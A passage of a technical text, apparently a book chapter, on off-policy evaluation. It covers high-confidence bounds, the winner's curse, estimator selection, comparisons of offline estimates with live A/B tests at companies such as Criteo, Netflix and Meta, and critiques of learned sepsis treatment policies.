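A team that mainly wants to avoid deploying a bad policy needs a value that the policy will almost certainly exceed. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived such a bound without assuming a bell curve. They scale the total reward $R_i$ of each trajectory to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by the trajectory's weight, and cap the product at a threshold $c$, giving $Y_i=\min(w_iR_i,\,c)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

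$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar Y$ and $s_Y^2$ are the mean and variance of the capped products.

Capping can only lower the average of non-negative numbers, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. Missing coverage doesn't invalidate the bound either, because unseen rewards count as zero. A small $c$ discards real rewards, while a large $c$ increases the last term, so Thomas and colleagues choose $c$ using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest.

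A test on 100,000 trajectories from a simulated car that must climb a hill compared the new bound with older ones. The average weighted reward was 0.191. The largest observed weighted reward was about 316, but the largest possible one was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest possible value, gave a 95% lower bound of −5.8 million. A bound that also uses the observed variance gave −129,703, one that depends only on the observed values gave 0.055, and the new bound gave 0.154.

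Guarantees that don't assume a normal distribution still require a lot of data. In the two-ad example, no weighted reward can exceed 8, so the team can set $c=8$ in advance. The 95% lower bound is then 8.03 − 2.03 − 0.69 = 5.31%, just below the current policy's 5.33%. A normal approximation on the same log gives a one-sided lower bound of 6.8%, which is high enough to support the new policy.

Thomas and colleagues also tested the bound in a digital marketing simulator, built with data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. In the simulator, a policy chooses between two classes of ad up to 20 times for each user. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086, about 12% more. After 2 million simulated users, the bound for the new policy reached 0.077, enough to show an improvement with 95% confidence. It reached 0.0803 after 5 million, while Hoeffding's bound never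 exceeded −22.

The real site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it would take roughly a week or two to reach 2 million. A live comparison would need only about 14,000 users per arm to detect the same improvement, according to the rule of thumb for A/B tests. The offline guarantee requires about 70 times as much data in total, but it doesn't expose anyone to the new policy.

Later methods reduce the amount needed. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) presents a lower bound based on SNIPS that was tighter than its main competitors in the paper's tests. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) points to methods that use the fact that weights average 1 to construct the interval.

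Teams can also accept an approximate guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), by researchers at Adobe, describes a tighter bound that treats the average weighted reward as normally distributed, an assumption it calls "false but reasonable". *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) computes approximate bounds using the bootstrap and a learned simulator. An approximate bound seems reasonable for choosing ads when no weight is extreme, but less so where an error could kill someone. Even the strict bound holds only if the propensities are correct, the trajectories are independent and there is no confounding.

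### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose a team evaluates 50 equally good policies, and the estimates have independent errors. On average, the highest estimate will be about 2.25 standard errors too high. If every policy has a true click rate of 5.33% and the standard error is 0.7 points, the highest estimate will average about 6.9%. Researchers call this the *winner's curse*. An ordinary confidence interval around the highest estimate does not correct for it.

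Estimates from one log usually share some of their error, which weakens the effect. If the errors in any two candidates' estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the expected excess is about 1.0 standard error. This is one reason to rank all candidates on the same log, as Li recommends. If each candidate had a different log, the ranking would also depend on how well each log suits its policy.

A learning algorithm in effect compares far more than 50 policies. In Li's tests, doubly robust estimation on the data used to train the policy overstated its value by 7% on one dataset and 24% on another. Fitting only the reward model on separate data, a standard precaution for a fixed policy, made the bias worse. The policy had favoured people whose recorded outcomes were good partly by luck. When the reward model is fitted to the same records, its predictions already include some of that luck, so the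 doubly robust corrections are small. When it is fitted to separate data, the corrections add the luck back into the estimate.

The remedy is to estimate a policy's value on data that wasn't used to train or choose it. A team can train policies on one part of the log, choose among them on a second and estimate the winner's value on a third. If the three parts are equal, the interval around that estimate is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be with the whole log. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) allows the learning algorithm to see the contexts in the evaluation data but not the outcomes.

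Li used a variant that wastes less data. It trains a new policy on all but one part of the log, evaluates it on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. This reduced the bias by 58–92% in eight test settings. The estimate measures how well the learning procedure's policies tend to perform, not how well the exact policy the team deploys would perform.

The direct method can still fail when its model is fitted to separate data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example like this one. The benefit of a drug rises steadily with the dose up to 99% of the maximum, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fits nearly all the data very well, but it predicts that the maximum dose is best, with 99.5% of the greatest possible benefit, when the true benefit at that dose is zero. A second model fitted to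 separate data would be the same straight line and give the same wrong estimate.

They then simulated assigning refugees to cities, using data in which no policy could raise employment above its level under random assignment. The direct method still gave estimated gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in published studies of this problem. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that they collected from the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on such model-based evaluation. IPS and doubly robust estimates on held-out data remain valid if the propensities are known.

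Repeated testing creates a similar problem. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) presents a method that returns a policy worse than a chosen minimum with probability at most $\delta$. If a team runs it $k$ times, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can be as high as $k\delta$. The original paper gave $2\delta$, which *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) later clarified. Ten rounds at 5% could therefore mean a 50% chance. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of tests keeps the total at most 5%. The bound loosens slowly as tests are added, because $\delta$ enters it only through a logarithm. For 50 tests, the square-root term grows by about 44%.

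### Choosing hyperparameters and the estimator

*Hyperparameters* are the settings of a learning algorithm, such as the size of a neural network. In a game, researchers can tune them by letting each version play. With only records, they can train a policy under each setting and keep the one with the highest OPE estimate. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the main test of this idea is a 2020 study by Paine and others, which used FQE for the estimates. It adds that the method is circular, because FQE has its own hyperparameters and the records offer no direct way to tune them.

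The choice can also depend on which patients end up in the training data. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* cites evidence of this and a method that repeats the selection over several random splits. Each setting a team tries is another candidate, so the final estimate still needs data that wasn't used to make the choice.

Choosing the estimator is harder, because the best one is closest to a value nobody knows. In Li's benchmark, the reward model's prediction error on held-out data predicted no better than chance when the direct method would fail. Most of that error came from randomness in individual outcomes, which does not indicate whether the model's averages are right.

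Analysts can also test estimators on a problem whose answer is known. In 2023, Takuma Udagawa and colleagues proposed dividing a log into two parts that look as if different policies had produced them. Analysts can then estimate one part's average reward from the other part and see which estimator comes closest to the actual average. The two artificial policies should differ about as much as the real ones do, since an estimator that works for similar policies may fail for very different ones. For sequences of decisions, *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) proposes more algorithms for selecting an estimator and a protocol for testing them.

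In 2020, Yi Su and others suggested choosing settings such as the clipping limit by comparing intervals. The analyst starts with the least biased version and moves towards versions with less variance, stopping when an interval no longer overlaps all the earlier ones. In the two-ad log, IPS without clipping gives an interval of 6.6% to 9.5%. A limit of 7 gives 5.9% to 8.4%, which overlaps it and passes. A limit of 4 gives 3.8% to 5.2%, which doesn't overlap, so the bias from clipping at 4 is too large to accept. The rule needs a trustworthy interval to start from, and IPS may not provide one when the weights are extreme.

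Whichever method a team uses, it should choose the estimator before seeing the candidate policies' results. Otherwise it can try several estimators and report the one that favours the policy it already prefers. Selecting among estimators this way leads to the same winner's curse as selecting among policies.

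## How offline estimates have compared with live tests

An estimate can pass every check on the log and still be wrong, so testing its accuracy requires running the target policy and measuring its rewards. Past A/B tests allow many such comparisons. Analysts estimate the new policy's uplift using only the records from arm A, which ran the old policy, and then compare the estimate with the uplift measured in the test.

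### Criteo's 39 A/B tests

In 2018, Gilotte and colleagues compared offline estimates with the results of 39 live tests at Criteo, which together covered a few hundred billion recommendations. Each recommendation was a ranked list of products with a recorded propensity, and the reward was based on clicks.

Because there were so many possible lists, some weights were enormous. For one production test, the researchers looked for a clipping limit that would let them detect a 1% uplift. Keeping the variance small enough required a limit below about 100, but guaranteeing a small enough bias required one above $10^{23}$, so no limit met both requirements. The $10^{23}$ figure assumes the worst case, in which every list with a clipped weight would have earned the highest possible reward. The actual bias at a limit of 100 may have been much smaller than in that case, but nobody could tell from the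 log.

The researchers clipped the weights at 100 and tried to estimate how much reward the clipping had removed. The usual remedy is to normalise the clipped weights, which assumes that the clipped records would have earned the same average reward as the rest. They show how this can fail using an example with two groups of customers.

| | Registered customers | Unknown customers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
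| Share of customers | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Value of the current policy | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Value of the new policy | 12 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Share of weight left after clipping | 70% | 100% | 97% |

Registered customers make up 10% of the total and have an average value of 12 under the new policy, compared with 1 for unknown customers. The new policy shows registered customers more bargains, so its choices for them differ most from the old policy's, and clipping removes 30% of their weight. They contribute 0.1 × 0.7 × 12 = 0.84 to the estimate, and unknown customers contribute 0.9. Normalising divides the total of 1.74 by the remaining weight of 0.97, which gives 1.8. The new policy therefore appears worse than the current one, which is worth 1.9, although its true value is 2.1. The error arises because all the missing weight came from the most valuable customers, while the division corrects for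 it as if it had come evenly from everyone. Normalising within each group gives the correct values of 12 and 1, and weighting these by group size gives 2.1 overall.

One of the study's new estimators makes this correction for groups of displays with similar predicted rewards. Another corrects each display separately by drawing lists from the new policy and calculating how much clipping would reduce their weight.

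| Estimator | Correlation with online uplift | Precision | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Clipped and normalised | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Normalised within groups | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Corrected for each display | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

*The margins show 80% intervals from a bootstrap.*

Clipping alone missed nearly two thirds of the real improvements, while the best estimator missed about one in six. Gilotte and colleagues say the correlation was negative because clipping always underestimated the new policy's value, while more of the live tests had positive results than negative. The margin of error is wide enough that the true correlation could be zero.

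Even the best estimator predicted online results only roughly. Its precision was 0.56, so 44% of the policies it favoured were neutral or worse online. With a correlation of 0.49, the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in measured uplift.

Gilotte and colleagues consider rejecting a good policy offline (a false negative) much worse than live-testing a bad one (a false positive). The bad policy does harm only while the test runs, but the good one may never reach users. Suppose a good policy would raise clicks by 1% for a year, and a bad one would lower them by 1% on half the traffic for two weeks. Rejecting the good policy then loses about 52 times as many clicks as testing the bad one.

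This argument holds only if the harm is small and ends with the test. If a dosing rule raised sepsis mortality by 5 percentage points, about 25 more patients would die in a trial arm of 500, and stopping the trial would not reverse those deaths. Rejecting a good dosing rule also leads to deaths if the rule is never used, but researchers can gather more evidence and reconsider it.

### Replay on logs that were not random

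In *Comparing Offline and Online Evaluation Results of Recommender Systems*, Rehorek, Biza and colleagues (2018) tested three models on the "watch next" feature of the video service Showmax. They measured each model's click rate live and also estimated it by replay, which is unbiased when the logging policy picks uniformly at random. The Showmax logs came from an ordinary production recommender, so the replay estimates may have been biased.

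| Model recommends | Live click rate | Replay estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What similar users watched | 6.21% | 1.26% |
| Items with similar descriptions | 5.46% | 5.16% |
| Items that the same users liked | 3.84% | 3.69% |

The model that performed best in the live test ranked last under replay. The researchers point out that the other two models rarely agreed with the production system. When such different methods do agree, the recommendation is usually good, so replay scored these two models on their best choices.

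That explains why their estimates were too favourable, but probably not why the first model's estimate was so low. That model was nearly identical to the production system, which had a live click rate of 6.06%. The two agreed on 109,027 recommendations, which should have had a similar click rate. A fault in the matching or the logs may also have contributed.

Rehorek and colleagues propose a score that divides the number of recommendations that both matched the log and drew a click by the number that did either or both. The score ranked the model that did best in the live test first, but tied the other two at 0.022 although their live click rates were far apart. It also gives higher scores to models that resemble the production system, so it could miss an improvement that comes from recommending something different.

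### Two public datasets

Outsiders can't check either comparison because the logs are private. However, Criteo released a test bed of 103 million ad impressions with recorded propensities, which Lefortier and colleagues describe. The logging policy scored each candidate product and filled the ad's slots one at a time, choosing each remaining product with probability proportional to its score. Multiplying the probabilities for all the slots gives the propensity of the whole ad.

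To keep the files small, the release includes only a tenth of the ads that nobody clicked. Counting each of these once instead of ten times gives a click rate of about 5% for one-slot ads, when the true rate was 0.54%.

Weights can be extreme for ads with more slots. The recorded inverse propensity averaged 12 for one-slot ads and 3.5 billion for six-slot ads. The largest value among the 14 million six-slot impressions was over $2\times10^{15}$, so a single record could outweigh all the others.

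Researchers can use the test bed to compare methods for learning policies, but it contains no live results for the learned policies. They have to score those policies with another off-policy estimate, which they can't check using the test bed.

The Open Bandit Dataset contains live results because ZOZOTOWN ran both random choice and a learning algorithm on its site. The average reward in the algorithm's own log serves as its true value. That average also has some sampling error, but calculating it requires no propensities or reward models.

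The dataset's main limitation is that it covers only a few policies. An estimator that works well on data logged by a uniformly random policy may do badly when the logging policy strongly favours a few items, as production policies usually do.

### Combining several estimators

Estimates from the same log contain different errors, so a combination can be more accurate than any one of them. Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, borrows a method that medical researchers use to pool the results of several studies. The combined estimate is a weighted sum of the individual estimates:

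$$\hat V_{\text{comb}}=\sum_k c_k\hat V_k,\qquad \mathbf c=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the estimates, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The coefficients $c_k$ add up to 1, so the combined estimate is unbiased if all the inputs are. This combination has the lowest variance of any whose coefficients add up to 1.

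The coefficients can be negative. Suppose one estimator gives a click rate of 5.0% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and another gives 5.6% with a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the coefficients are 1.33 and −0.33. The combined estimate is 4.8%, below both original estimates, with a standard error of 0.45 percentage points. When the noisier estimate is the higher one, both are probably somewhat too high, and the formula corrects for this.

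On the men's fashion campaign in the Open Bandit Dataset, Jeunen combined SNIPS, doubly robust estimation and the best additive correction. The combined confidence interval contained the true value and was 47% as wide as the narrowest of the three individual intervals. Narrowing the interval that much by collecting more data would take over four times as much data. The gains on the site's other campaigns were smaller.

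The size of this gain is hard to explain, because Jeunen and Gupta later proved that SNIPS behaves like an additive correction in large samples. Mixing SNIPS with the best additive correction would then only give another additive correction, which can't improve on the best one. Most of the gain should therefore come from the doubly robust estimate, yet leaving that estimate out changed the result least. The method also estimates the covariances from the log, and errors in them could make the interval too narrow. Both problems are reasons for teams to test the method on their own data before relying on its intervals.

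Including a biased estimator can also make a combined estimate worse. In simulations, the direct method received a large coefficient because its variance was low. This helped when data were scarce, but at around a million records the method's bias became the main source of error.

### Netflix and Airbnb

Netflix sends a small share of its traffic to a randomised policy and records the propensities. Kong, Abbasi and colleagues used these data to evaluate new ways of choosing the artwork and video previews for each title, then ran A/B tests (*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, 2026). Each figure below is a change relative to the older system.

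| Change | Offline IPS estimate | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Artwork: add image features | −0.3% to +1.1% | −0.03%, not significant |
| Artwork: one model for all formats | −0.3% to +2.2% | +0.02%, not significant |
| Artwork: both changes | −0.1% to +5.7% | +0.13%, significant |
| Previews: add visual features | +0.33% | +0.187%, significant |
| Previews: add visual, audio and text features | +0.38% | +0.193%, significant |

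*The offline ranges for artwork cover five display formats.*

The offline estimates correctly identified the best artwork system, but they also favoured the single model without image features in three of the five formats, although its live result was flat. The offline reward is a member's response to one image or preview, while the live metrics cover viewing across the service. An offline estimate can therefore be accurate for its own reward but a poor predictor of the metric a company uses to decide whether to adopt the change.

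The overall gain also depends on how often each format appears. The largest offline gain was 5.7%, for a format that Netflix then made the main one on its redesigned television home screen. The live gain rose to 0.23% during that launch.

For previews, Kong and colleagues note that both methods rank the two systems in the same order, but the systems' live results differ by only 0.006 percentage points. If the reported p-values were just under the 0.02 threshold, each live result had a standard error of about 0.08 points, so the test can't show which system is better.

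Another Netflix study, *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much viewing Netflix would lose by removing a row of titles that editors had put together for the home page. The researchers compared sessions that included the row with sessions in which it was eligible but not included, weighting both groups by the recorded selection probabilities. They then multiplied the difference by the share of all sessions in which the row was eligible.

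In 11 A/B tests that removed rows, the offline estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured effects, a correlation of 0.91. If each test supplied one independent point, the correlation's 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.98. Guo and colleagues tried several estimators before settling on a self-normalised one. If they used these same tests to choose it, the agreement on new tests would probably be lower.

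Airbnb uses a partly live method that compares the results one ranker shows for each search with those another ranker would have shown the same user. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.65 between this method's results and those of later A/B tests across 30 experiments. The method used much less traffic than the A/B tests, but most of its failures involved user signals that update in real time. It gives both rankers the same signals, while in an A/B test each ranker's signals come from its own users.

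*Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) reports a strong correlation between offline estimates and A/B test results. The projected benefit of the new recommenders is much less certain, ranging from 9 to 54 million extra transactions over six months.

### Advertising systems without usable propensities

Many advertising systems can't supply the propensities that Netflix records. An ad may pass through several models, an auction and a set of business rules, and the system usually picks the highest-scoring ad without any randomization.

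In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) estimate the weights for Meta's ad system with a classifier that predicts which policy produced each impression. If it gives an impression a 30% chance of coming from the new policy and a 10% chance of coming from the current one, the weight is 3. They use these weights to train a reward model that is accurate for the ads the candidate policies would show, and then apply a doubly robust correction.

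Malmir and colleagues tested the method on five candidate policies that had each served live traffic. Over 50 random subsamples of the data, it picked the best candidate 44% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and 24% for IPS with estimated weights. Its estimates of the policies' click rates were off by an average of 2%. But the candidates were nearly tied, and the one that the reward model ranked first led the runner-up by an average of only 0.15%. The order of the two reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. The researchers conclude that these candidates should go to an A/B test.

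In simulation, the same method picked the best policy in 90–99% of trials. The simulated candidates were designed to differ in steps of 5% of the current policy's value, which makes the choice much easier. Simulations with such large differences can therefore overstate how well a method will choose between similar production models.

The Meta results also show that an estimator can predict values accurately and still rank candidates poorly. IPS was off by 4% on average but did poorly at picking the best candidate, while the weighted reward model without the correction was off by 12% and picked the best candidate 40% of the time. An error that shifts every estimate by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

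Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Determinism*, studied ad auctions at the Korean internet company NAVER, where the true propensities are all 0 or 1. They replaced these with approximate probabilities based on how the highest competing score varies between auctions. In a two-week A/B test of two click models, their estimates predicted the direction of the difference 92.9% of the time, or on 13 of 14 days, and had a correlation of 0.65 with the daily live differences. A simpler version of the method was right on 11 days.

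A gap of two days in one test is weak evidence that the new method is better. If one model won on most days, an estimator that always favoured it would also score well. Scoring well was easy in the paper's simulation, where all six new policies beat the logging policy. Plain IPS got every direction right even though its error was 73 times that of the clipped, normalised version.

*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two offline scores, one of them from FQE, with four live comparisons. The offline and live results broadly agreed in direction, but the researchers don't claim that either score estimates the live results without bias. They had also accidentally lost the weights of one tested model, and repeating an old comparison requires the exact policy as well as its logs.

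### Which policies reach a live test

Several of these results rest on very few live tests. The NAVER study and the ranking-metric study on a short-video platform each drew their evidence from a single change. Most of the studies also come from companies that evaluated their own methods on private data, and a company has little reason to publish a comparison that failed.

Random error in the A/B tests also lowers the correlations. Even a perfect offline estimate would not correlate perfectly with the measured uplift unless the analyst corrected for that error.

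More seriously, these comparisons leave out policies that never reach a live test. NAVER cancelled the A/B test of one new model after giving it a low offline score, so the company never found out whether the score was right. Spotify also evaluates policies offline first. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) used clipped weights on seven days of logs to compare ways of mixing music and podcasts on the app's home page. Criteo's false negative rate of 0.16 comes from completed A/B tests, so it applies only to policies that someone had already thought worth testing and omits any good ones that offline screening had removed.

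This selection can also make an estimator look worse than it is. Suppose the true uplifts of all a team's ideas have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the offline estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation between estimates and true uplifts is then 0.89. If the team tests only similar ideas, whose true uplifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the estimator is as accurate as before. Estimators with modest correlations in production studies may therefore still be good at catching very bad policies. The studies don't show whether they are, because companies rarely run a policy they expect to do serious harm.

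## What the evidence shows in medical treatment

A company can check an offline estimate against an A/B test within weeks, but medicine has hardly any such comparisons. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies from the past decade in which researchers learned treatment policies from health records. Forty-five evaluated the policies only on past records, two used simulated patients, and three tried a policy on real patients. Most of the medical evidence therefore concerns only whether the estimates hold up when someone changes the evaluation method, the reward or the preparation of the data. Much of it comes from studies of sepsis.

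### The AI Clinician

The best-known of these policies is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They learned it from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, using data from the day before the estimated onset of sepsis to two days after. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and assigned each step to one of 750 states based on the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements. Each action combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressor, including no dose, which gave 25 possible actions. The reward depended only on whether the patient was still alive after 90 days.

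Using weighted importance sampling, Komorowski and colleagues estimated that the policy's value was reliably higher than that of the doctors' treatment. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. In records from other American hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses came closest to the recommended ones. This last finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because doctors tend to give unusual doses to patients who are doing badly. A policy that recommended any typical dose would probably show the same pattern.

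Gottesman and colleagues warned that the estimate for a learned sepsis policy can depend on a handful of patients. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned good treatment. They also objected to the four-hour steps because they can hide rapid changes in a patient's condition, as Sun and Tang (2025) note in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. A patient whose blood pressure collapses and recovers within one step may look stable.

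Komorowski and colleagues responded to reviews of their work with a more detailed account of the method. In 2022, members of the group checked how often the policy made four kinds of hazardous decision that clinicians had defined. It made three kinds less often than the doctors did, with no significant difference for the fourth. This gives some reassurance about glaring errors, but it doesn't show that the policy would save lives.

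### How withholding treatment can score well

Suppose 1,000 patients are recorded in the same severe state, with very low blood pressure. Doctors give 990 of them a vasopressor, and 396 (40%) die. Of the ten who don't receive it, two die. Under a policy of withholding the drug, each of those ten patients has a weight of 100, and the estimated mortality is 20%, so the policy appears to halve the death rate.

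The ten patients probably did well for reasons that the doctors could see but that are missing from the records. One may have had a faulty pressure sensor, and another may have been awake and improving. Withholding the drug from the other 990 could kill many of them. Doctors almost never leave such patients untreated without a good reason, so the records contain almost no evidence of what would happen if they did.

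Luck can produce the same result without any hidden factor. The 750 states and 25 dose combinations make 18,750 pairs of state and action, many of which occur in only a few patients. If three patients in a state went untreated and each had a 40% chance of survival, all three would survive 6.4% of the time, or in about six of every 100 such states. An algorithm that picks the action with the best average outcome would recommend no treatment in those states, which is the winner's curse applied to doses rather than policies.

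Gottesman and colleagues saw this pattern in sepsis data in 2018, when their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the highest organ-failure scores. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Aggressive treatment therefore had poor recorded outcomes, and there was little evidence that minimal treatment would be worse.

Missing information can also make a treatment look more useful than it is. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues found that their learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors gave the drugs to only about 40% of these patients, and the share fell rapidly in the last ten hours. Some families had decided, after talking with the doctors, to stop life-prolonging treatment, but the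 data did not record those decisions. Patients left untreated for this reason almost always die, which can exaggerate the apparent benefit of vasopressors.

### When random doses beat a learned policy

Studies of sepsis differ in how they define rewards and estimate a policy's value. Some reward survival at 90 days, while others add points for better organ-failure scores. Some use weighted importance sampling, and others use doubly robust estimation or a direct method. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how much these choices matter by running more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with the same 25 dose combinations as the AI Clinician.

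They also corrected several details of the original setup. For example, they removed the amount of fluid given in the current four hours from the patient's state, because it is part of the action. They replaced survival at 90 days with survival to hospital discharge, which depends more directly on treatment in intensive care. They also excluded patients with gaps in their records, where earlier work had treated the steps on either side of a gap as consecutive.

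The apparent performance of the learning algorithms varied greatly with the evaluation method and the reward. In some cases, a policy that chose doses at random scored higher than the learned policies. A random policy should do very badly, because at one decision in five it would give the highest level of vasopressor regardless of blood pressure. If a learned policy scores lower than that, either the policy is dangerous or the score is wrong, and in both cases the result doesn't support a trial.

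Luo and colleagues point out that many published studies left out comparisons with random policies or with simple imitations of the doctors. These comparisons are easy to run and can expose a faulty evaluation, but passing them proves little, because a policy can beat random doses and still be worse than the doctors.

### An estimate that depends on two patients

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) includes such comparisons. It presents R-LLMC, a policy built on a language model that the researchers trained to predict doctors' doses from a text description of the patient. Every four hours, the policy draws eight candidate treatments from the language model's predictions. A separate model makes two estimates of each candidate's long-term value, and the policy picks the highest-rated candidate, favoring those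 on which the two estimates agree.

The selection step can move the policy far from the doctors' practice. Suppose doctors choose a treatment 10% of the time, the language model assigns it the same probability, and the value model rates it highest. The policy then chooses that treatment whenever it appears among the eight draws, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. For a patient who received it, the ratio at that step is 57% to 10%, or 5.7, and the product over ten such steps is about 36 million. The test patients averaged nearly ten decisions each.

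The reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, reduced by 1% for each four-hour step before the outcome, so a policy's value must lie between −1 and 1. The table gives the estimates for 500 patients held out of training.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | FQE estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (fitted model) | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Language model without medical training | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 |
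| Numerical imitation of the doctors | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| Random choice weighted by the value model | 1.136 | 0.617 | 2.7 |
| Uniformly random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

R-LLMC's estimated gain over the doctors is 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The study warns against reading its values as changes in mortality. If the discount is ignored, this gain would mean that mortality falls by almost 11 percentage points, from 15% to below 5%, which would be an extraordinary effect.

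Other rows give reasons to doubt the doubly robust estimates. Two of the estimates lie outside the possible range. The estimate for the numerical imitation is a stronger reason for doubt. The researchers trained it on the same doctors' choices as the model that represents the doctors, so its estimate should be close to 0.667, but it is −0.481. The estimate for a language model that only imitates the doctors is −0.108. Small differences from the fitted doctors' model, multiplied over a whole stay, were enough to move these estimates by about 0.8 to 1.1, several times R-LLMC's reported gain.

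By the end of treatment, one patient accounted for two thirds of R-LLMC's total weight. The bootstrap leaves out any given patient in about 37% of its resamples, and without this patient the estimate depends heavily on a few others. It can't show what would have happened with a different 500 patients, who might have included other people with extreme weights. The bootstrap also keeps every fitted model and the number of deaths fixed, and its interval doesn't account for confounding.

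FQE's predictions alone put R-LLMC 0.118 above the doctors, and the weighted corrections add the other 0.096 of the doubly robust gain. FQE also gives the doctors a value of 0.567, 0.100 below their doubly robust estimate. That is a large disagreement for a policy whose outcomes are in the records, and it is nearly as large as the gain FQE predicts. Both methods favour R-LLMC, but the doubly robust estimate uses FQE's predictions, so their agreement is only weak support.

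Finally, 47% of the step ratios reached one of the clipping limits, 1/20 and 20. If the fitted propensities are right, the ratios average 1, so at most 5% can reach 20. At least 42% were therefore at the lower limit, where R-LLMC was at most a twentieth as likely as the doctors to give the recorded treatment. Removing the limits only changed the estimate from 0.881 to 0.877, so clipping does not explain the gain. But the policy disagreed with the doctors so often that their records provide little evidence of how well it would work.

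The researchers also applied the language model to 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, where mortality was 34%. This time they mixed each policy with the doctors' practice until no ratio could exceed 20 and the effective sample size met a minimum. The estimated gain fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so this evaluation, the more reliable of the two, showed no clear improvement. The patients and the set of actions also differed, so the mixing may not explain the whole drop.

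### Advising only where doctors disagree

One way to get more evidence is to recommend a change only where doctors already make different choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this for patients with low blood pressure in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*. They used data from 15,653 intensive-care stays and considered four actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both fluids and vasopressors.

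They looked for groups of similar patients who had received different treatments. From 102,844 points in time, they identified 19 such groups, which they call decision regions. Their policies make a choice only when a patient enters one of these regions and otherwise follow common practice. With so few regions, clinicians could look at every recommendation.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
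|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Reward for higher blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Reward for lower predicted mortality | −0.48 | 785 |
| Reward for survival | −0.30 | 705 |

*Higher values are better.*

The effective sample sizes are hundreds of times as large as R-LLMC's, but the policies can't discover a treatment that doctors rarely use or correct a mistake that nearly all doctors make. Decisions outside the regions also inflate these sample sizes, because the policies copy current practice there.

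Reviewing the recommendations revealed problems that the scores had not shown. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies advised no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been too ill for treatment to make much difference in the records. Even with an effective sample size above 700, the advice could also reflect unrecorded reasons for withholding treatment, as in the example of the ten untreated patients.

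Other recommendations made more sense. In one region, patients had slightly low blood pressure but otherwise reassuring measurements. Doctors usually gave vasopressors, while two of the policies advised waiting. A clinical study could test this specific suggestion.

### Time steps and misaligned records

Doctors act in response to events, but most studies first divide the records into equal time periods. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found that 43 used data resampled in this way.

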